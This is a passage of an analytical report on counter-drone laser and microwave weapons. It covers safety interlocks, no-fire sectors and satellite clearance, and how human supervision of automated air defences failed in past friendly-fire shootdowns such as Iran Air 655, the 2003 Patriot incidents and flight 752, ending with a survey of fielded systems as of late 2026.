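Military aircraft can identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, and most airliners broadcast their position. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken part, as the helicopter in the example does.

A crew can also identify an aircraft by where, when and how it flies, which the Army calls procedural identification. For example, if the procedure is for friendly aircraft to enter from the south at 300 metres, a helicopter pilot who knows this can identify the helicopter as friendly by following that route, even if its transmitter is broken. The Air Force describes base defence zones with set procedures for entry, exit and identification. Inside the United States, airspace that the FAA has closed or restricted can also help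 with identification. The FAA prohibits flights in certain airspace over the Navy's submarine bases at Kings Bay, Georgia, and Bangor, Washington, partly so that guards can more easily spot an aircraft that should not be there.

These zones work only if pilots know about them. In April 2026 the FAA said it would warn pilots near the southern border about increased use of anti-drone lasers (DroneXL, 2026). The warning helps pilots who are planning a flight, but a medical crew answering an emergency may not have time to read it. The base therefore needs a direct link to medical flight dispatchers and someone on duty who can suspend a firing order when a dispatcher calls.

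A no-fire sector is an area of sky or ground into which the weapon may not fire. It can be fixed, to protect a hospital's landing pad or a fuel store, or it can move with an aircraft whose position the system knows. The whole cone of a microwave beam has to stay out of the sector, so the crew has to aim farther away from it than with a laser. If drones approach directly over the hospital, the commander has to decide whether to leave that direction undefended or cover it with another weapon.

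### What an interlock can and cannot check

A safety interlock enforces such limits automatically. AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026) describes how this works on LOCUST. Each time the operator presses the fire button, the system checks that the laser points away from no-fire sectors, that it has locked onto a target, that its parts are working safely, and that the safety switches and software permit firing. The command system can also block the shot if its radar and transponder data show a protected aircraft nearby. If any check fails, the laser does not fire, and the system can switch the beam off within fractions of a second. AeroVironment says its team has engaged over a thousand drones in the last four years without incident. Most of these checks concern geometry or the machine's condition, which software can assess faster and more reliably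 than a person.

Suppose the helicopter's transmitter does work, and the interlock blocks any shot within one degree of the helicopter. At 2 kilometres, the helicopter crosses that two-degree strip in 1.2 seconds, so the laser crew loses at most one burn. The microwave weapon would have to keep its whole cone outside the same margin, which would block it for 7 seconds. It could still fire about 4.5 seconds after the drones came within reach, with plenty of time left. With the transmitter working, the interlock would keep the helicopter out of both beams even if a person's only decision were to activate the weapons.

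Without the transmitter, the result depends on whether a person or another sensor has marked the helicopter as protected. In the example, the software has marked it as a target. The laser is pointing away from every no-fire sector, has a good lock and is working properly, so every check permits the shot. An interlock cannot determine an aircraft's intent or whether its label is correct, and the crew may mistake an all-clear signal for confirmation that the target is hostile.

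AeroVironment calls its safety layers independent. Independence matters because if three checks each miss one dangerous shot in 100 and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a million. But if all three rely on the same track and it is wrong, they can all miss the same one in 100. Another check is therefore most useful if it draws on a different source, such as a camera or a telephone call from the hospital.

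The company also says that the beam spreads beyond its focus and loses nine tenths of its intensity within a few hundred metres. With the mirror and spot sizes assumed earlier, this is correct for a drone at 1 kilometre, where the beam loses that much in about 170 metres. For a drone at 3 kilometres, the same loss takes about 1.5 kilometres. Even at the shorter range, spreading protects an aircraft's skin much better than a pilot's eyes. A 20-kilowatt beam that misses a drone at 1 kilometre is still about 240 times as intense as full sunlight when it reaches the helicopter at 2 kilometres.

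When an interlock blocks a needed shot, the display should show which check failed so the crew can decide whether to wait a second for an aircraft to pass or switch to another weapon.

### Clearing laser shots with satellite operators

Laser crews cannot see most of the satellites above them, so the US military manages the risk of hitting one before firing. The US Department of Defense's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016) requires military organizations to register with Strategic Command any laser that may point above the horizon. Strategic Command sorts lasers and their uses into three categories by risk. Category I needs no further clearance and includes any use below the horizon, such as a laser that fires only at drones in front of a hillside. For Category II, the user must notify Strategic Command before firing, and for Category III the user must also coordinate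 the firing with it.

No crew could do this in 42.5 seconds. The instruction therefore allows Strategic Command to waive notification and coordination for specified activities over a specified period. That period should be long enough for the laser to be used effectively but short enough to maintain oversight. The waiver is a form of pre-authorization and has the same weakness, because whoever grants it does not know which satellites will be overhead when the drones arrive.

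Satellites follow predictable orbits, so software can reduce this weakness by blocking the laser only when a satellite is due to pass. A satellite passing directly overhead at 500 kilometres crosses a two-degree strip of sky in about 2.3 seconds. Each interruption would therefore be brief, although interruptions for many satellites could add up to a serious delay. The instruction calls for mobile software that can keep pace with operations. The instruction does not cover microwave weapons.

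### Stop controls and event logs

If the user has to hold down a trigger, as with the laser Atherton fired, a distracted or injured user stops the beam by letting go. A veto requires the supervisor to act, so the weapon keeps firing if the supervisor looks away or the connection fails. A designer can reduce this danger by making the weapon stop when it loses contact with the supervisor. An enemy might then jam the connection to stop the weapon, so a cable may be better where jamming is likely.

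The supervisor also needs two separate controls, one to skip a target and one to stop all firing. A supervisor with only the second would have to halt the defence against 30 drones to save the helicopter, and may hesitate to do so.

After an engagement, reviewers can use an event log to check whether the chosen arrangement works in practice. The log should record what the operator saw, which label and priority the software gave each target, when someone approved or refused it, and which interlocks blocked a shot. If the operator approved 20 targets in half a second each, reviewers could tell that nobody had examined them, even though the unit's procedures required authorization of every shot. Reviewers should also examine blocked shots, because each may be a mistake that an interlock happened to catch.

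The Department of Defense requires users of lasers pointed above the horizon to report any firing outside the authorized limits. Strategic Command then asks satellite operators whether the firing caused harm. A base could apply the same rule to protect aircraft and report every shot that broke a limit, even if it hit nothing.

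## How well people have supervised automated air defences

For more than forty years, ships and bases have used air defences that can fire without human approval. In each accident described below, a person took part in the events that led to the shot. That person usually misjudged what the target was, and in one case did not realise that an order would make the weapon fire.

### How older systems divide the work

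Patriot, a US missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies what the radar finds but cannot fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can influence the system at only a few points in this mode, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with air and missile defences for more than 35 years.

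Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, so its computer is much more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. When the US Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It dropped that instruction after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles.

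The table compares Patriot with other systems, mostly from the catalogue of air defences by Bode and Watts.

| System | What the computer can do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun on ships | Detect, track and fire at missiles and aircraft within set limits | Controls the gun, or switches it to automatic and watches |
| Phalanx gun on land | Do the same against rockets, shells and mortar rounds | In British use, authorizes firing |
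| Aegis, a combat system on US warships | Track over 100 objects, match weapons to them and run the firing sequence | In the 1988 version, works out what type of aircraft each object is |
| Patriot | Classify objects and, in automatic mode, fire | Authorizes each shot, or stops shots in automatic mode |
| Iron Dome, an Israeli defence against rockets | Propose a plan of action | Accepts or overrides the plan within seconds |
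| Tor-M1, a Russian-made missile system | In automatic mode, target anything that does not identify itself as friendly | Authorizes launches in manual mode, or supervises |

Several short-range systems in the catalogue take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. A prepared operator who needs three seconds to approve a familiar target, as in the earlier drone example, might just have time to do so, but an unfamiliar target would take too long.

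### Iran Air 655 and a misread altitude

The next table sets out four mistaken shootdowns. In only two of them did the equipment itself present the target as a missile.

| Aircraft | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | Time to decide | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An aircraft climbing | A fighter descending towards the ship | About 4 minutes | The captain decided to fire |
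| British Tornado, 2003 | A missile coming at the radar | The same | About 1 minute | The crew launched |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | A ballistic missile might be coming | Often too little to ask for permission | An officer readied the launchers, and one fired automatically |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | An approaching object, without a picture of civil air traffic | A cruise missile | About 10 seconds | The operator fired after failing to reach a superior |

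On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The missiles killed all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that the official inquiry found the ship's Aegis combat system had given the crew accurate data. The crew had reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing.

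An automatic change of track number may explain the error. Aegis first called the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another US ship had given it. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about track 4474 would have got the altitude of that descending aircraft. Operators may instead have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for a shrinking altitude.

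The display made either mistake easier. It showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a battle operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that developed Aegis, had pushed in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. His managers replied that the screen had little room, that operators might have too much to read, and that the radar's wide beam could distort the calculation. Jaffe told Ding that some of these objections were valid.

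The crew of the Vincennes also had reasons to expect an attack. A year earlier, the captain of another US warship, the Stark, had held fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to shoot first. The Vincennes crew sent the airliner several warnings and took its silence as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. The officer in charge of air defence did not check the airliner's altitude on the display.

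A nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His crew recognised the airliner's civilian signal at almost the same moment that the Vincennes fired. So people could interpret the data correctly, though the crew of the Sides was probably under less pressure. The captain of the Vincennes had more than five times as long as the 42.5 seconds in the drone example, but the extra time did not help because nobody used it to check the one fact that mattered.

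### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending to land, killing both men on board. The Patriot's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong label to the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq had, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado did not answer when the battery asked it to identify itself. Its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment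 was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air traffic.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives a figure of less than ten seconds, which may describe how fast the crew fired, but the official inquiry is the better source on how long it could have waited. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the Tornado's label as the aircraft's path changed. The operators made the decision to fire and followed their rules, but Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they had little reason to doubt what the screen showed.

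Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. About ten days later, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

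An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the officer had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight. The safeguard itself was badly designed, because in automatic mode the order to prepare the launchers also released them to fire. The system therefore fired without anyone deciding to shoot, even though a person was at the right point in the engagement chain to make that decision.

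The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. The board also found that Patriot's identification equipment performed poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

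### Flight 752 and crews that work alone

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked bases housing US troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. An Iranian commander later said that air defence crews were on the highest alert and had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles.

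The operator mistook the airliner for a hostile target, although its speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor all suggested otherwise. He had about ten seconds to interpret the data. He tried to ask for permission to fire but could not get through, because the network was either jammed or overloaded. This account warrants some caution because most of it comes from the commander, who gave it after another official had called a missile strike "scientifically" impossible.

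A Tor-M1 usually works alone, without a connection to the national radar network. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also partly cut off. The same was probably true of the crew of the Buk missile launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. Experts cited by Bode and Watts suggest that the launcher was operating without its usual command vehicle and had no link to civilian air traffic data. All three crews could fire at an aircraft much more easily than they could identify it.

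### The Gettysburg and the 2026 war with Iran

The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also has Aegis, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. They thought two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier were anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The two airmen in the first jet ejected before a missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

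Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew of USS Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the identification system had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the people on watch did not know the identification system was failing that night. They therefore took the lack of a friendly signal as evidence that the jets were not friendly, when it was caused by a fault in their own equipment.

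Stopping took even longer than making the mistake. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, a watch officer who could have ordered a ceasefire did not do so for almost five minutes. In that time, the laser in the drone example could engage 60 targets. The earlier assumption that a supervisor could notice a mistake and stop the beam in three seconds looks optimistic for a confused crew in combat.

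Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. But the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and the U.S. Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup" on board, meaning nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. The identification fault affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

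It is less clear that automation contributed to the friendly-fire losses in the 2026 war with Iran. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March, US time, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery on the ground. Later reports suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, but US officials had not confirmed this at the time, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that three Iranian pilots said on state television that their own raid caused the confusion, though they have an obvious interest in the claim.

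On 4 December a US F-16 pilot had to eject after what the military calls "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Phillips 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). The F-16 was at least the fourth US fighter lost to apparent friendly fire in this war (Abraham 2026, *Iran war*). If the later reports about Kuwait are right, other aircraft brought down all four.

Abraham also recalls that US fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. Pilots in direct control of their weapons misidentify aircraft too. An automated defence should therefore be judged against real people under pressure, not an observer who never makes mistakes.

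### What automation has stopped

Restricting automation can also lead to deaths. Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, but he considers a high level of automation necessary against ballistic missiles because those engagements are too fast and complex for a person to control each step. He warns that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack.

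In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that it appears to have shot down all nine. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, since permission would often have come too late. No more missiles arrived, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested.

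An automated defence can also fail by missing a real threat. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran, and the system failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Ding notes that specialists knew about the error and had already written a correction, but did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Requiring an operator to approve every shot would not have helped, because the system could no longer track the missile accurately.

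### Why nobody knows the error rate

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, an error rate of 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. Ding seems to include an incident in which a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16. The F-16's pilot destroyed the radar with a missile before Patriot fired.

The small size of the sample matters more than the choice between 11 and 12 engagements. Two errors in 11 engagements are statistically compatible with a true error rate of about 2% to 52%. Both counts also leave out every friendly aircraft that Patriot correctly ignored. If 20,000 friendly flights had passed within its reach (an assumed figure), it would have shot down one in 10,000. A commander can use the error rate per engagement to judge how often a Patriot shot was a mistake, but a pilot needs the rate per flight to judge how dangerous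 it was to fly past.

Success rates are just as uncertain. After the 1991 war, the US Army said Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. It later reduced this to 79% of those fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). The audit office of Congress put the figure at 9%, and the Israeli military at 2%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute that followed. Because experts can disagree this much about whether a missile was hit, published success rates for new weapons deserve careful checking.

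These figures rarely include near misses. Hawley heard of several close calls from 1991, and a US pilot complained in 2003 that Patriot radars were locking onto friendly aircraft "on a regular basis". Armed forces also keep many of their rules of engagement secret, so outsiders often cannot tell which mode a weapon was in. Without that information, they cannot compare how often a system errs with and without human approval.

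For the same reason, a long service record is limited evidence of safety. By one estimate, about 850 Phalanx guns have been sold, and none of the accidents described here involved one. That could be because crews seldom switch the guns to automatic. Nobody has published how many hours the guns have spent in that mode near friendly aircraft.

### Staying alert and doubting the machine

After the 2003 shootdowns, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. The general described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people find it very hard to stay alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. He said that when something does happen, they are slow to notice it and need more time to understand the situation before they can step in. He bases this on long experience and earlier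 research into automation, not on an experiment of his own.

The Army had made the problem worse after 1991 by relying more on the automatic mode while giving operators less training and staffing crews with less experienced people. Hawley argues that automation often requires more skill, because an operator has to understand the system well enough to recognise when it is wrong. Much of the training consisted of fixed drills, which taught crews to carry out a procedure correctly but not to question whether it fitted the situation.

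Suppose a system labels one friendly aircraft in 100 as hostile, and a human operator must approve every shot. If the operator catches nine out of ten of these errors, the crew fires at one friendly aircraft in 1,000. If the operator has learned to trust the system and catches only two out of ten, the crew fires at eight in 1,000.

Telling operators to trust the computer less is too simple a remedy, however. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a wrong label, but the crew of the Vincennes overlooked a correct altitude reading, which showed that the airliner was climbing. In both cases the measurements were a better guide than the conclusion drawn from them, since the Tornado's flight path would soon have shown that its label was wrong.

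The Army has since taught Patriot crews to question the computer's labels and to practise on cases like those of 2003. Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Such tests are useful evidence because supervisors are there to handle surprises, but many tests contain no real surprise. Government auditors found that crews in early Aegis trials could work out the general direction, timing and type of the coming threat, partly because other aircraft left the area just before a test began.

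### Has human control become "meaning-less"?

Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defences has become "meaning-less" in two senses. In some engagements, operators have so little time and such complex tasks that their control has no real significance. Control has also come to mean less over the years as successive upgrades moved tasks from people to computers. In their view, armed forces have thereby set an unspoken standard for how small the human role may be, while diplomats are still discussing what the standard should be.

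The 2003 F/A-18 shootdown and flight 752 support the first sense well. Iran Air 655 is a weaker example, because the captain had four minutes to decide, the computer's data were right and another crew judged the same aircraft correctly. Bode and Watts reply that the main cause was the complex interaction between people and machine. That is plausible but hard to test, because it could be said of almost any accident involving a computer.

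Bode and Watts's choice of cases is a more serious limitation. They studied accidents closely, but not engagements in which an operator prevented one. Their cases can therefore show how supervision fails, but not how often. They also describe their catalogue as indicative, because many of the systems' capabilities are secret.

Others had already judged some of the same weapons more favourably. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seem to remain under meaningful human control. It reasoned that they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. The British government told Parliament in 2014 that even Phalanx needs a person to authorize firing. Bode and Watts doubt that an override or an authorization means much if the person has only seconds to judge.

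Ding agrees that these systems set their operators up to fail, but traces this to software design. Developers often asked for operators' views only when it was too late to change the basic design. If he is right, armed forces can restore some control by involving operators earlier. Hawley accepts highly automated defences if crews know the systems' weaknesses and have the expertise to supervise them. "Meaning-less" seems a fair description of control by a crew that has seconds to decide and no independent information, but too strong for air defences in general.

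### What carries over to lasers and microwaves

These accidents matter for weapons aimed at drones too, because crews can mistake a crewed aircraft for an uncrewed target. In three of the four shootdowns in the table, the crew thought it was dealing with a missile, as did the crew of the Gettysburg. A rule that limits a weapon to uncrewed targets protects people only if the crew or the computer can tell whether a target is crewed.

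Missing identification signals will probably mislead the crews of laser and microwave weapons more often than they misled missile crews, because many friendly drones cannot send such signals. The mistake near Fort Hancock in 2026 also involved a friendly drone.

Laser crews have some advantages over Patriot crews. Small drones are slow, and the laser's camera can show the operator what the beam will hit, whereas the Patriot screen showed only a symbol. The camera also gives some protection against false tracks, because it has nothing to lock onto in empty sky. It could still lock onto a real aircraft nearby, as the Patriot missile did in 2003. A microwave weapon that fires in a set direction without a camera check would lack this protection.

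A crew with a truck-mounted laser at a remote post could easily be as isolated as the crew that shot down flight 752. The laser crew needs a link to civilian air traffic data. If that link fails, holding fire would be a sensible default against a drone that only seems to be watching the base, but dangerous against one that is diving at it.

Crews also have little experience with new weapons. The Vincennes was the first Aegis cruiser to see combat, and several senior people in its control room were reportedly uncomfortable with the computers. Hawley advises users of any new automated system to expect a period of discovering what it can do. Staff at a base where drones regularly appear could use that period to record every label the software gives and compare it with what the object turned out to be. They would then know the software's error rate in their own airspace before letting its labels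 determine what the laser fires at.

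## Fielded laser and microwave systems and how they are operated

Few crews have fired a laser or microwave weapon at a hostile drone outside a test. Reported laser kills in Russia and Ukraine have not been independently confirmed, and Laser Wars counts only Israel and the United States as having publicly verified kills. The table lists the main systems as of late 2026.

| System | Type and power | Intended targets | Status | Strongest evidence of use |
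|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST (US Army) | Laser, 20 kW; 30 kW in the next version | Small and medium drones | In use in the United States; earlier deployments overseas | At least 11 drones at the Mexican border |
| HELIOS (US Navy) | Laser, at least 60 kW | Drones and small boats | On one destroyer | A test against a drone at sea |
| Iron Beam (Israel) | Laser, about 100 kW | Drones, mortar rounds, non-ballistic missiles | One delivered, not operational in August 2026 | Combat use of a forerunner in 2024 |
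| DragonFire (Britain) | Laser, about 50 kW | Drones | In trials, due on ships from 2027 | Tests against fast drones |
| Leonidas (US Army) | Microwaves | Small drones, including swarms | Six prototypes; part of the homeland trial | Tests against swarms |
| Silent Hunter (China) | Laser, advertised at 30 kW or more | Small drones | Exported | Sales abroad |

### Lasers that US forces already use

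LOCUST has the longest record of the American lasers. The Army began sending 20-kilowatt versions overseas in 2022, probably to the Middle East, according to *US Military Awards First-Ever Laser Weapon Production Contract* (Keller, 2026). Officials have never confirmed whether those lasers shot anything down. A version mounted on light vehicles has been at the Mexican border since at least July 2025. On the night of 25 August 2026, soldiers used it to bring down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, the first time the US military has announced destroying an adversary's drones with a laser. Axios' *Why this summer was defined by laser weapons*, published on 9 September 2026, reported that the total had reached at least 11.

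CBS News (2026) reported that US Northern Command confirmed the first three shootdowns but gave no details of the operation. According to an Army photo caption in Lopez (2026), *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, the military considered a drone hostile because it was used in direct support of activities that threatened troops and border agents. Software that only recognizes types of drone could not have reached that conclusion, because it depends on what the drone was doing there. The caption does not specify who reached the conclusion or how long that took.

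The lasers are spreading quickly. *Laser Weapon Now Guarding Trump's Mar-a-Lago Estate* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that at least one LOCUST was guarding the president's Florida estate by early November. The US Air Force disclosed in July that it had several Boeing Compact Laser Weapon Systems in Europe. The Pentagon chose the Boeing laser, a LOCUST on a pallet, Firefly and Leonidas for its homeland defence trial (*Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program*, 2026).

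The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run* (2026) lists the five bases in the trial. Their crews will have very different identification problems. Naval Base Kitsap in Washington includes the submarine base at Bangor, where the FAA already prohibits flights in some airspace. Fort Bliss in Texas is next to El Paso and its airport. The other three are Fort Huachuca in Arizona, Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota and Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri.

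Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has written that the question is no longer whether these systems work but how fast the fleet can get them. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the counter-drone task force running the trial, agrees that the science works, but told DefenseScoop that "we need to figure out how to use them successfully in an operational context" (*After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year*, 2026). Ross describes the evidence better, because crews who burn a drone on a test range don't have to find out whose it is.

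The Army has ordered 26 of the next version, the 30-kilowatt LOCUST X3, for $464.8 million. *US Army buys laser weapons in a $464.8m contract* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it carries AI targeting software made by AeroVironment. The first should arrive by the summer of 2027, and Army officials hope to give it to soldiers by early 2028. Kirk Williams, chief engineer of the Army's directed energy office, would love to keep that first laser for testing and training, but he says in *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (Bernstein, 2026) that every capable counter-drone system the Army produces tends to get deployed somewhere. If the first X3 went straight to a base, crews would lose a chance to learn which mistakes its software makes before those mistakes matter.

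The X3 will also have to pause between bursts, although officials talk of an unlimited magazine. Keller reports that the Army requires it to run at full power for a minute and then recharge in no more than four minutes. In four minutes, drones flying at 40 metres per second cover 9.6 kilometres, so a second wave could start well beyond the horizon of a small radar and still arrive before the laser was ready. A crew expecting a second wave would have to save some shots for it, and a system that fired automatically at every drone within reach would need a rule to do so.

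### Lasers on ships

Nine US destroyers carry lasers, according to TWZ (2026). Most are ODIN, a weaker laser that dazzles a drone's camera but does not burn through the drone. HELIOS, made by Lockheed Martin, is the one meant to destroy targets. The destroyer USS Preble fired it at a drone in a 2024 test. Lockheed's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was testing a laser with the Navy in the Red Sea (Keller, 2025). The manufacturer's statement does not show that a laser has destroyed an attacking drone there.

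Lockheed built HELIOS to work with Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. A HELIOS crew may therefore depend on the same kinds of tracks and identification signals that misled the crew of the Gettysburg. Aegis can run the firing sequence for missiles, but this doesn't show that it can fire the laser without a person.

Britain plans to put DragonFire on a destroyer from 2027. In trials the government announced in November 2025, it shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour, or about 180 metres per second. A drone at that speed would cross the 1,700 metres of the earlier example in 9.4 seconds, compared with 42.5 seconds for the slower drones. If DragonFire had to hold its beam on one spot for the typical ten seconds, the drone would fly 1.8 kilometres during the burn. The crew would have to decide while the drone was still several kilometres away, when the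 camera shows it in less detail.

### Israel's combat use and the delay to Iron Beam

Israel used a laser in combat almost two years before the United States announced its first border shootdowns. In May 2025 it released footage that reportedly shows a laser downing several Hezbollah drones during the invasion of Lebanon in October 2024. Laser Wars identifies the weapon as Iron Beam, but the Israeli military didn't receive its first complete Iron Beam until December 2025, so the footage presumably shows a prototype or a smaller forerunner.

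Iron Beam was still not operational eight months after delivery, according to a senior defence official cited in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026). Earlier in the year, Yuval Steinitz, chairman of the manufacturer Rafael, had estimated that the remaining work would take a few days. Rafael officials now say that the laser needs adjustments. The defence ministry has not ordered more systems. Rafael intends Iron Beam to stop drones, mortar rounds and non-ballistic missiles up to about 10 kilometres away.

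Steinitz also thinks Rafael can scale up the technology in the coming years to intercept ballistic missiles, according to Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome*. This claim is more doubtful than the original claims for Iron Beam, because a warhead is much harder to burn through than a drone.

Israel tested Iron Beam together with Iron Dome in mid-2026 (Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*). *Iron Dome's next leap* (Bihler, 2026) reports that the ministry and Rafael said the tests proved new capabilities against rockets, cruise missiles and drones. Iron Dome's operators accept or override a plan that the computer proposes. If the laser becomes another weapon in the same plan, its operators may well have the same few seconds to accept or override it, but a joint test does not establish this.

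### China, Ukraine and the spread of lasers

Laser Wars' *The Geography of Military Laser Weapons* (2025) counted 16 countries with high-energy lasers in October 2025 and ranked the United States and China as the most advanced. Chinese lasers had also reached Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Belarus. The best known are Silent Hunter, which China sells abroad, and LY-1, a larger naval laser displayed at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade can confirm that the hardware exists, but not how well it works or who fires it. Buyers can also set their own firing rules, so even a full account of Chinese practice would not establish how a Saudi or Russian crew uses the same laser.

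The newest claim comes from an adviser to the Ukrainian president, who said that a Ukrainian laser had shot down a jet-powered Russian drone for the first time, according to *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* from INSS, an Israeli research institute. Unofficial sources identified the drone as a Geran, which is related to Iran's Shahed. If confirmed, this would be a harder test than the border shootdowns, because the target was fast and used in a war.

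### The Army's microwave programme

The US Army has received six Leonidas prototypes and plans to buy no more for now, according to Laser Wars. This is surprising because Leonidas has the best published results against swarms. The Pentagon has still included it in the homeland trial, which will give officials evidence about cost and daily use that a demonstration cannot. The Army's only 300-kilowatt laser will also remain a prototype, and the Army will use what it learned from it to design a later laser.

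A June 2026 demonstration for Hegseth also included a microwave version of Coyote, a Raytheon interceptor that flies towards the drones. Carrying the microwave source to the target avoids much of the power loss over distance. In principle, it also lets a crew decide first whether to launch and later whether to emit the pulse. The crew could launch early and keep trying to identify the drone while the interceptor was on its way, provided the interceptor had a link that let them call off the pulse.

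### Who selects the target and who fires

The next table shows what manufacturers and officials have said about control. "Unclear" means that the statements described here do not settle the point, whether or not the government keeps the answer secret.

| System | Who selects the target | Who fires | Automatic firing mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST | An operator, with software that helps to aim | The operator, if automated checks permit | Unclear | AeroVironment; a Pentagon official |
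| Firefly | An operator | The operator | Unclear | KBR, the supplier |
| Leonidas | A person chose the drone in one demonstration | Unclear | Unclear | Epirus, the maker |
| HELIOS, Iron Beam, DragonFire, Silent Hunter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None |

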